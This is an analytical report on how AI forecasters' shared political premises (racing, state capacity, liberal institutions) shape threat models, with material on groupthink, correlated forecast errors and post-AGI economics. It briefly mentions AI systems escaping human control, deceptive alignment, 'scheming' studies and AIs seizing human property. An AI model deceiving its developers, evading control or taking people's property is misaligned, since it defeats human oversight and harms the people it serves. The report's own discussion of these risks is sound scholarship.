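# How AI developers' shared political assumptions shape their threat models and forecasts

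## The assumptions in question and how they can affect a forecast

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Many of the best-known ones come from people who build the systems or work on making them safe. Such a forecast needs both technical premises, such as how quickly the systems will improve, and political ones. Whether a dangerous system gets built and released depends on what rival companies do, what governments can stop and which institutions still work at the time, so the forecaster has to make assumptions about each. A political assumption is a premise about power, institutions or collective action that an author takes as given. People disagree about whether AI forecasters share such assumptions and, if they do, whether this limits what they can foresee.

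### Who writes the forecasts, and in what form

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their staff. The AI safety community is a looser group of researchers, funders and writers, inside and outside those companies, who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The two groups only partly overlap. A safety researcher at Anthropic belongs to both, an OpenAI engineer who tunes servers and does no safety work is only a developer, and a forecaster at an independent institute belongs only to the safety community. So data on company employees, such as their political donations, is evidence about forecasters only to the extent that the two groups overlap.

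People disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple account that it includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argue that this fits badly with how people in the field talk about their own work. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a narrower community that grew up around the study of threats to humanity's survival and around effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. Its members find one another through web forums, career advice and prize competitions, and they now hold posts across the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* also describes these researchers as having built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Much of the writing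 does not go through academic review. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a review of work on existential risk from AI, cite an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps and under what conditions. For example, a terrorist might use an AI system to design a pathogen, or the system itself might escape human control. In another threat model, gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. The choice of threat model matters for policy. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* considers the proposal to make AI companies legally liable for harm. If the danger is an uncontrolled system built during a race with China, a lawsuit would come too late to help. If the danger is malicious use, liability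 may work, because this threat model includes the political assumption that the people who would enforce liability are still around to do so.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, such as "a 40% chance of AGI by 2030". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, while superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and scenarios serve different purposes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls its scenario *AI 2027* a descriptive forecast and planned its next one as a recommendation to the US government. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five stories for civil servants to test policies against, and the office declined to estimate how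 likely any of them is. Predictive accuracy is therefore a fair test of *AI 2027* but not of those five stories.

### Three political assumptions

The competition assumption is that firms and states will keep racing to build more capable AI. Imagine a scenario in which a company finds signs of deception in its newest model in March but releases it in April anyway, because a rival is two months behind. Nobody in the scenario contacts the rival about a delay. Perhaps nobody would, but the author has assumed this, and the plot depends on it.

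State capacity is a government's ability to carry out a particular task, such as inspecting data centers or directing firms. A forecaster who writes that Washington learns of a reckless training run in June and stops it by July is assuming that officials know where the computers are, can tell what is running on them, and have the staff and legal authority to switch them off. Forecasters can overestimate state capacity in this way, or underestimate it by supposing that governments will merely look on. The assumption of a capable state is often implicit in a more familiar one, such as stable property rights. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on economists' models of a world with AGI, points out that a property right is often a row in a database, and that it holds only while a state has the force, the capacity to monitor and the will to enforce it.

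In this report, "liberal norms" means elections, courts, property rights, free speech and limits on rulers. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a similar list of markets, elections, the separation of powers, and rights of property, contract, speech and voting. A forecast can assume that these norms will last. For example, someone might predict that AI will make ordinary people rich by 2045 because voters will choose to tax AI profits and share the money. This requires that votes still count and that companies still pay the tax, even though they may no longer need the voters' labor. A second form of the assumption is that a good outcome would preserve liberal institutions, whether or not anyone expects them to last.

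### Values, beliefs and modeling premises

Someone who complains that AI forecasters "assume liberal democracy" could mean that the forecasters want it, that they expect it to survive, or that they held it constant to keep the model manageable. A hypothetical forecaster might favor strict regulation of technology companies, expect the US Congress to pass no serious AI law before 2030, and build a model in which the law never changes because modeling legal change would double the work. Her political value, her belief about how politics works and her modeling premise all concern regulation, but none of them follows from the others.

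Each also requires different evidence. Donations and party loyalties are evidence of what people want, but only weak evidence of what they expect. A belief about politics can be right or wrong, so history and argument can count for or against it. The useful test of a modeling premise is to change it and see whether the result changes.

The British scenarios show how harmless such a premise can be. The Government Office for Science deliberately left out any policy intervention by the UK government so that officials could add their own policies and compare. No reader would conclude that the office expects its own government to do nothing. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* goes further by varying competition rather than assuming it. Each of its five core scenarios has a section of stated assumptions, and one of the two variables that separate the scenarios is whether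 a single actor dominates AI development or several compete.

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* accepts narrow models if they state their assumptions, but objects to presenting them to the public as full forecasts. The paper illustrates the problem with a result that depends on ten considerations, any one of which could overturn it. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the ten as independent, which political conditions seldom are (a state that can enforce property can probably collect taxes). The true figure would therefore usually be higher, but still far below what a confident summary suggests.

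A person who adopts a premise can also come to believe it. The AI Futures Project warns that its own method carries this risk, because people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely, and writing a scenario in detail makes it very easy to imagine.

### How a premise comes to be shared, and to go unnoticed

Background beliefs also affect which facts a forecaster counts as evidence. In *Evidence and Hypothesis*, the philosopher Helen Longino (1979) argued that a fact does not by itself determine what it is evidence for. A parent who sees red spots on a child's stomach will take them as evidence of measles if he believes they are a symptom of measles, or of a stomach disorder if he associates them with that instead. Longino held that science works the same way. Someone who already believes the sun is at the center will take the regular alternation of day and night as evidence that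 the earth spins, while someone who believes the earth is at the center will take it as evidence that the sun circles the earth.

If two AI companies release new models in the same week, an analyst who assumes they are racing will see one rushing to answer the other, while an analyst who thinks companies mostly follow their own product schedules will see a coincidence. If everyone in a group of analysts assumes a race, they will count every such week as further evidence of one.

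Longino's remedy was criticism from people with other starting points, not giving up on evidence. *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* lists what this requires: public places for criticism, a community whose beliefs change in response to it, public standards to argue by, and equality of intellectual authority, so that nobody wins by power or by shutting dissenters out. Under those conditions, no set of assumptions prevails "simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility". Invisible assumptions may be a problem in work on AI risk. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few took account of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. However, their sample leaves out the blog posts and scenarios in which developers and the safety community do much of their forecasting.

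The social science term "epistemic community" comes up constantly in this argument. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) defined it in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expert networks, as a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy enterprise. Haas treats shared values and shared causal beliefs as separate requirements. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies the term more loosely, requiring only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. A group could meet those conditions and still disagree about whether the US and China can strike a deal. The label is not an insult, as the issue Haas introduced covers expert groups that shaped nuclear arms control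 and the protection of the ozone layer.

In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis meant the term as an insult and deliberately chose a word that sounds like one from Orwell's *1984*. He had studied the American failures at the Bay of Pigs and Pearl Harbor and in the Korean and Vietnam wars, and used the term for what happens when the wish to agree becomes so strong in a close group that it overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. His symptoms include self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and a picture of the enemy's leaders as too evil to negotiate with. Members mostly silence their doubts without intending to, because they have absorbed the group's norms. Janis added that close groups need not suffer from groupthink, and later critics such as Aldag consider the research support for it very thin.

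A field can also settle on an answer too early without anyone suppressing the alternatives. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how one influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause of peptic ulcers. Research on the bacterial hypothesis nearly stopped, and a few stubborn dissenters kept alive what turned out to be the right answer. So political agreement among AI forecasters would not by itself establish groupthink, and the premise they share could be wrong even if there were none.

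### What a fixed premise does to a number

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30% if racing continues and 5% if it stops. A forecaster who takes racing as certain reports 30%. Another gives racing a 70% chance and has to weigh both cases:

0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 5% = 21% + 1.5% = 22.5%

These two people agree completely about the technology. The 7.5-point gap between their forecasts comes from their political assumptions, and it equals the chance that the fixed premise is false (30%) multiplied by the difference the premise makes to the risk (25 points). If either number is small, fixing the premise changes the forecast little. Had the risk without racing been 28%, the second forecaster would have said 29.4%, and the gap would have been only 0.6 points. A fixed premise can also lower a forecast, as when someone sure that governments will end the race forecasts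 5%.

The 70% is a political judgment like any other, so the 22.5% that depends on it isn't neutral. The main merit of the 70% is that other people can see it and argue with it. The 30% figure is also acceptable if the forecaster presents it as the risk *if racing continues*.

The effect on advice can be larger than the 7.5-point difference suggests. In the second forecaster's calculation, lowering the chance of racing by ten points lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 points, so a treaty's benefits can be weighed against its drawbacks, while the first forecaster's calculation includes nothing that a treaty could change.

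### Why more forecasters may not help

Averaging many people's forecasts works very well for independent errors, since one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. But *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which analyzes panels of evaluators, gives the general rule that averaging does not reduce the part of a bias that every judge shares. If 100 forecasters all take racing as certain and their answers scatter around 30%, the average will be close to 30%, and adding more forecasters who share this assumption will not bring it closer to 22.5%.

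Usually people's errors overlap only in part. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, and suppose every forecaster is equally accurate. The variance of the average of n forecasts, a measure of how far it tends to stray, is then one forecaster's variance multiplied by r + (1 − r)/n. For m fully independent forecasters the multiplier would be simply 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

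n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 forecasters and r = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) similarly found that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

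| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Down each column, the effective number of independent members soon stops growing. Its ceiling is 1/r, where r is the correlation between members. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of only 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent members. Adding members still reduces random noise, so the panel looks more and more reliable. In an example from *Decision System Engineering*, twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would, yet their random noise falls to 0.29 of a single member's, so their average is steady but nearly as biased as one person's opinion.

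*Odds Law* adds a qualification for yes-or-no questions that a group decides by majority vote. If a shared factor makes the voters less reliable but leaves each more likely to be right than wrong, a large enough group will still reach the right answer. Adding voters fails to solve the problem only when the shared factor can make the whole group more likely to be wrong than right. A mistaken premise about whether rivals will cooperate could plausibly do that.

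Nobody knows r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and the 0.5 above is only an illustration. Measuring it would take many resolved questions of the same kind, and a catastrophe that ended the forecasting would provide no usable data. There is reason to expect r to be well above zero among people who read the same forums. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites experiments in which group members who could see one another's predictions became more alike in their errors, which could hurt the group's performance. Under the formula, going from 100 forecasters to 1,000 at r = 0.5 adds almost nothing, while lowering r to 0.25 among the original 100 nearly doubles the number of independent forecasters they are equivalent to, to 3.9. Recruiting people with different politics might lower r. Asking the same people to start again from a different premise might also lower it, though by less. Earlier research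 cited in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found that this method improved the average of a single person's guesses.

### Four views

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a close-knit field with its own forums and funders, and one view that builds on this description is that such a community limits the threats its members can imagine. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticizes economic models in which AI changes nearly everything while property, markets and the state carry on as before. Goldstein and Salib reply that liberal institutions are a sound premise, because markets and democracy have already carried societies through upheavals that clever people expected to end in crisis. The AI Futures Project relies on detailed scenarios, arguing that having to write down what happens next, and why each actor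 would go along with it, exposes an author's assumptions to criticism.

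## The view that a close-knit field limits its own threat models

The sociologists' case starts with how people enter the field. Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors open *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Nobody lies to her or silences her, but she notices only at this point that the community behind her reading and her career is also shaping what companies, journalists and officials think about AI.

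A history like hers can narrow a threat model only if the field is close-knit, that closeness spreads beliefs as well as friendships, those beliefs include political premises, and those premises lead the field to miss threats that outsiders can see. The evidence that the field is close-knit is good, but the evidence gets weaker with each later claim.

### Four places where beliefs spread

Ahmed described the origins of the study in Justin Hendrix's interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). In 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding effective altruist causes on a large scale through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had noticed a tight cluster of people at AI events for years, and wanted to know what the money would do for a community that already had members in influential places. The study is qualitative. It describes the practices that sustain the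 community at four sites, and does not measure how many members hold which beliefs.

On this view, the field narrows its thinking partly through its web forums and through career advice that steers newcomers toward jobs the community considers important. Anyone can read the forums, but according to Transformer, a researcher who wants to join the AI Alignment Forum must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting good work on LessWrong, its larger parent forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written from inside the field, warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts, or notice that they are confused, and still accept the conclusions.

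The criticism also applies to forecasting. People repeat a figure such as "10% by 2070" more readily than the reasoning behind it. Bareis and colleagues argue that publishing such numbers gives forecasters the standing of experts and is an implicit demand for action. That seems right, but the criticism overlooks how numbers help people notice disagreement. Without them, two people who both call a risk "serious" may never discover that one means 2% and the other 60%.

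The AI safety community often publishes research papers without outside review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says one reason non-academic safety researchers give for avoiding the usual venues is that they already work with everybody they want to talk to.

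In a pilot study, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations in substance (*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). One person coded all the papers, and with such a small sample the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. The study had no comparison group from the rest of machine learning, so it cannot show that safety research is checked less than other machine learning research.

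The last site is prize competitions, where funders choose the question but can still reward answers that contradict their own. In 2022 the Future Fund published its probabilities about AGI and offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would move them a long way in either direction. A year later Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, gave a second prize to an essay by David Wheaton on deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends during training to share its developers' goals. Wheaton put the chance of this happening by default below 1%.

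Money connects all four sites. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which names it as its own main funder. People who take the money do not always share the beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors treated FTX grants like any other grant and used them to get out of a semester's teaching. She has also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who said they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. Ahmed finds this worrying because the community grows without anyone taking responsibility for its ideas. Membership is therefore also a poor guide to what a person assumes.

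### Three pictures of the future

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three groups picture AI risk, using one manifesto-like text for each. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents the existential-risk camp. MIRI is a long-established organization that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. A statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who study present harms such as surveillance, labor exploitation and racial bias.

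They read each text along four dimensions: the future society it describes, the social groups and values it favors, where it places AI in the history of science and technology, and how much people can still change the outcome. The texts disagree on most of these about as much as one would expect. MIRI values human survival above all else. Andreessen puts growth first and treats regulators as an obstacle to it. DAIR wants technology to be accountable to marginalized communities, and defends the choice not to build a harmful system.

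On the last dimension, Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the three texts are alike in being deterministic, because each presents the future as settled unless people adopt its author's remedy. MIRI's remedy is a global "off switch", Andreessen's is free markets, and DAIR's is grassroots action and a redistribution of power.

This stretches the word "deterministic". "We will crash unless you brake" is a conditional forecast, and saying it would be pointless if the driver could not brake. MIRI blames the danger on a competitive arms race and then asks governments to end the race by agreement, so it can hardly regard racing as inevitable. The comparison better supports the more modest claim that each text emphasizes one kind of actor. Someone who had read only MIRI would think mostly about governments acting together, while someone who had read only Andreessen would think about entrepreneurs.

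Oldenburg and Papyshev analyze only one text per camp, which is a small sample, and they call their analysis a snapshot. MIRI also doesn't represent the safety community well. Many safety researchers work for the companies whose main project MIRI wants to stop, and whether to stop it is a fundamental political disagreement.

### What the academic papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues reviewed a larger sample of 81 papers. In September 2024 they found 233 entries on AI and existential or catastrophic risk in two academic databases, then removed duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each remaining paper, asking how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions it mentioned.

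Many of the papers define AI by comparison with humans. A considerable share tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or some other inner state, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire it. One supposes that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality. The papers very often include calculated dates and probabilities. Bareis and colleagues list background conditions that the papers leave out, including the geopolitical struggle over chips, financial bubbles, right-wing populism and China's own vision of AI. A paper by Leggett is a rare exception in the sample, comparing AI beyond human control with a corporate market machine that already manipulates people for returns on capital.

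The omission is real, but the closeness of the AI safety community does not explain it well. Bareis and colleagues reviewed academic publications, which much of that community bypasses, and some of the concerns in them, such as machine consciousness, would puzzle a safety researcher at an AI company. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) describes the companies' safety frameworks as converging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. None of these threats requires a conscious machine. If academics outside the community's forums also leave out politics, the cause may be their training. Most of the authors that Bareis and colleagues reviewed are computer scientists and engineers.

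Leaving a condition out is also different from denying it, and how much the omission matters depends on the claim. A paper on whether a misaligned system would resist being switched off can ignore the supply of chips, but a paper that predicts when humans will be disempowered has to consider it, because it affects the date. One of the 81, by Dung, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Supporting that claim requires a view about industry and government.

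Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritize. Their review doesn't establish this, because an unstated premise makes an argument incomplete, and whether the argument is also wrong depends on the premise. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish in places the two databases don't cover, so the sample may make the academic debate look more uniform than it is.

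### Who writes with whom

A field's closeness is easier to measure than its members' shared assumptions. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety is from AI ethics, the neighboring field that studies present harms such as biased or unaccountable decisions. From 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keyword lists and then a language model to select those on either subject, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, pure ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with more than one paper.

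In this network, 83.1% of collaborations are between two people on the same side. Of the collaborations that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are with another safety researcher, and the equivalent for ethics is 68.2%. This separation is large. Based on these figures, the two groups take part in collaborations about equally, so random pairing would put about 51% of collaborations on the same side.

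However, 51% of the 4,564 authors have a mixed record. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every author counted belongs to one side, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either excluded the mixed authors or assigned each to a side. Either way, the 83.1% doesn't show how many regular authors already work on both sides.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety researchers to ethics researchers and found that most pass through a small elite. To put this finding in perspective, they also ran a test that kept the network as it was but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

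| Measure | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains passing through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains passing through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Most of the dependence on a few hubs remains when the labels are random, so that part comes from co-authorship patterns in AI generally. The difference between the fields in the last row is real but moderate.

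A gap in co-authorship does not show that either side ignores the other's ideas. People read, cite and argue with work they would not co-author, and Roytburg and Miller say they measured only social and institutional separation. Cardiologists and dermatologists presumably also write mostly with their own colleagues, and that does not show that either group misunderstands disease. However, the study leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the most close-knit part of the safety community does much of its writing, so it may understate how separate that part is.

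Silva used 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences to compare what AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about. In 2020 only 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted were about safety, but by 2025 the share had reached 6.4%. Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers but in only 11% of the safety papers, and just 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

Part of this contrast comes from how the papers were sorted. A language model assigned each paper to exactly one class, and the definition of ethics already included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics whoever wrote it. Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision. The company frameworks are better evidence of a limited threat model because they govern what companies do, and most of them set no threshold at which discriminatory harm obliges the company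 to act. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. Neither the paper counts nor the frameworks show what safety researchers assume about racing or the abilities of governments, the premises that matter most for a forecast.

### Is it groupthink?

Transformer describes a bubble "where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". It also quotes researchers who use the word "groupthink" about studies of AI "scheming", where a system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare these studies with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, and warn that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect powerful AI soon may over-interpret what they see.

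Irving Janis expected groupthink when a cohesive group was also cut off from outside experts, had a leader who promoted a preferred answer, had no methodical way to compare options, and drew its members from similar backgrounds. He thought stress made it more likely, especially when members saw little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

The AI safety community is cohesive. Transformer reports that its researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends and partners in the same office or at one of the AI companies. They are also under stress, since some of them expect AGI within a couple of years. Surveys are the way to find out how similar their backgrounds and politics are. The community's insulation is harder to judge. The field bypasses journals, but it argues in public, and Krueger used LessWrong to publish his complaint about how the site looks to academics.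 The field's record on procedure is mixed. Writing down probabilities is more methodical than most political commentary, but Navaie found no independent verification.

A leader is the condition for groupthink that fits this field worst. Janis was writing about small groups that had to make a decision, such as a president and his advisers, and nobody holds a comparable position in a field spread over many organizations. Funders and large employers come closest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But he also publicly called that enthusiasm "misguided", and groupthink is supposed to discourage such open dissent.

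Two of Janis's groupthink symptoms, the illusions of invulnerability and of unanimity, are hard to find in a field whose members constantly discuss catastrophe and disagree about how likely it is. MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence derived from current methods would lead to human extinction. According to Bareis and colleagues, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that building AI from language agents could lower the chance of such a catastrophe to about 0.05%.

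This disagreement is strong evidence against the claim that the field enforces unanimity, but it does little to rebut the claim that its members share a political premise. People can differ enormously over how hard a machine is to control while all assuming, without discussing it, that nobody will stop the race. Their estimates would then range from near zero to near certainty and still share the same error.

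The companies resemble Janis's cases more than the field does. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who examined research before publication, mostly for how it would look. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. This pressure comes from management rather than friendship, and it discourages alarming forecasts. According to Transformer, company leaders also argue that they must build powerful AI quickly, before the bad guys do. That argument resembles one of Janis's symptoms, seeing the enemy as too evil to negotiate with, and it directly concerns the competition assumption.

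In a 1993 review, Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller concluded that most of the support for groupthink theory came from case studies of decisions already known to have failed, and that experiments had seldom tested the whole model. James Esser's 1998 review was more favorable to the theory, but it also found little consistent evidence that cohesion, which is central to Janis's account, makes decisions worse. The evidence on leaders is stronger. In a 1985 experiment by Carrie Leana, groups with directive leaders considered fewer alternatives than groups with participative ones. In the same experiment, members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of non-cohesive groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted.

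If that research applies here, friendships in Berkeley are weak evidence of bad forecasting. It matters more whether employers and funders make their preferred answer known before the research begins. OpenAI's review process suggests that some employers do. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, awarded a prize to a skeptical essay, which suggests that it will at least pay for an answer opposite to the one it prefers.

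### The critics' politics, and arguments from origins

The critics belong to communities of their own. Oldenburg and Papyshev call DAIR's perspective "inherently left". Silva openly works from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's critique of Western ideas of the human, and lists in advance the results that would count against the paper's expectations. Ahmed told Hendrix that the urgency of AI safety is "manufactured" and that policymakers should turn to problems with solutions they can test.

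The study by Ahmed and her co-authors appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. One of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed each other's papers. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf explained that reviewers at other venues had objected to papers that explicitly discussed power or seemed negative about the computing community. Similarly, most academics dismissed AI safety as a fringe subject for years. Both groups doubted that the usual venues would give them a fair hearing, so they built their own and gave up some outside criticism.

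In a more sweeping argument, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace both the AI safety movement and the leading AI companies to a set of ideologies they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They connect the bundle to the history of eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that profit is at most half the explanation for these companies, and that two of DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI because of ideas from this movement.

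Torres also concedes that many employees reject the worldview or don't know how close they are to it. The bundle may therefore help explain why some people founded AI companies, but not predict what an engineer or forecaster at one of them assumes today. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who write as left-wing futurists, object to treating a varied set of movements, some with a strong left wing, as a single reactionary project. The fear of losing control of machines is also older than several parts of the bundle. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning in 1960 of the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine", some fifty years before effective altruism had a name.

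Knowing exactly how a belief spread doesn't settle whether it is true. Suppose fifty researchers think that the United States and China will never agree to slow down, and all of them got the idea from the same essay. Their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the essay itself, just as a hundred forecasters with correlated errors provide only as much information as a few independent ones. The essay could still be right, but finding out would take evidence about treaties, inspections and what the two governments want, which a study of forums and prizes cannot provide.

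## The view that forecasts wrongly hold today's institutions fixed

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher at Charles University in Prague, objects to what forecasts leave out and says little about forecasters' social ties or funding. In his essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), he argues that economists who model a world with AGI change a few parameters, such as the cost of intelligent work, and leave the structure of society unchanged. An economic model reduces the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit thinks the mathematics is usually right and the hard part is deciding what to leave out. Economists made those decisions for economies in which people do the work, own the property and want the goods.

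One of Kulveit's two named targets, *Capital in the 22nd Century* by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, makes a good test case. It starts from the fact that capital and labor depend on each other. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, its returns fall and wages rise, which has limited inequality. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit, because each extra robot would stay useful and the share of income going to owners would rise toward 100%. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same returns, the Gini coefficient for income (0 if everyone earns the same, 1 if one person earns everything) might settle at around 0.95. The paper puts today's US figure at 0.42. Because the rich save more and invest better, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing unless governments everywhere tax capital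 progressively.

Everything in Trammell and Patel's forecast after the robots arrive depends on institutions. In *Dos Capital*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists premises that they leave implicit: people continue to own most of the capital, their property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale, and a working government can tax the owners.

### Four premises that AGI could break

Kulveit's clearest example is property, which lasts only as long as a state enforces it. Communist and colonial regimes seized property without AI, so anyone who assumes it will stay secure is assuming something about who will hold power.

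Guive Assadi defends the premise even for a world in which AI systems have no use for human workers. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he contrasts this with Goldstein and Salib's proposal, in which AIs still hire people. Assadi would let AIs own property. He argues that people could then live entirely on their investments, and that AIs would leave them alone because seizing human wealth might damage the capital markets that AIs also use. In *The case for AI property rights*, he adds that everyone fears being next once expropriation becomes normal. Mowshowitz replies that AIs might agree to take human property while respecting one another's, as has often happened to groups with wealth but little power. This reply has some historical support, since American settlers who took land from Native Americans went on trusting their own land titles. Assadi's deterrent works only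 if AI owners would see seizing human property as a precedent for seizing theirs.

Economists also usually take people's preferences as given and fairly stable, and judge an economy by how well it satisfies them. Kulveit compares people dealing with far more capable AI systems to a five-year-old whose parents can change most of her preferences, often just by pointing out consequences she hadn't thought of. If AI systems could do this to adults, customer satisfaction would be weak evidence that the economy was serving them. But advertisers already shape what people want, and economists' models of demand have remained useful, so the assumption about preferences fails only if AI persuasion is much stronger than a good advertising campaign.

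To model competition, economists need to be able to count the competitors. This is easy with bakeries but harder with AI systems, which a company can copy, split or merge. A thousand sellers running copies of the same AI model might set prices like a thousand rivals or like one monopolist. It is also unclear whether AI would make firms grow or shrink. In Ronald Coase's theory, a firm exists where organizing work internally is cheaper than buying it on the market, and AI could cut both costs.

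The last premise is the distinction between capital, which people own, and labor, which people do. Slave economies had already blurred it before AI. A tractor makes a farmer more productive but can't learn to keep the accounts. AI systems blur the distinction because they can be produced in large numbers, like tractors, and can also learn new tasks, like farmers.

This matters for comparative advantage, a standard reason to expect that people will always find work. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour of typing costs her an hour of legal fees. An AI system with typing to do can start another copy of itself. If the copy costs ten cents an hour to run, nobody will pay an equally fast human typist more than that. Comparative advantage still holds, but the wage is too low to live on. Kulveit's argument depends on copies being cheap. While computing power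 is scarce, running another copy means giving up some other use of the machine, and human workers keep more of their value.

### Ten premises at 60% each

Kulveit calculates a 0.6% chance that ten crucial considerations all go the usual way if each is 60% likely to do so. The figure is only an illustration, and it depends on the strong assumptions that the ten are independent and that any one failure overturns the result.

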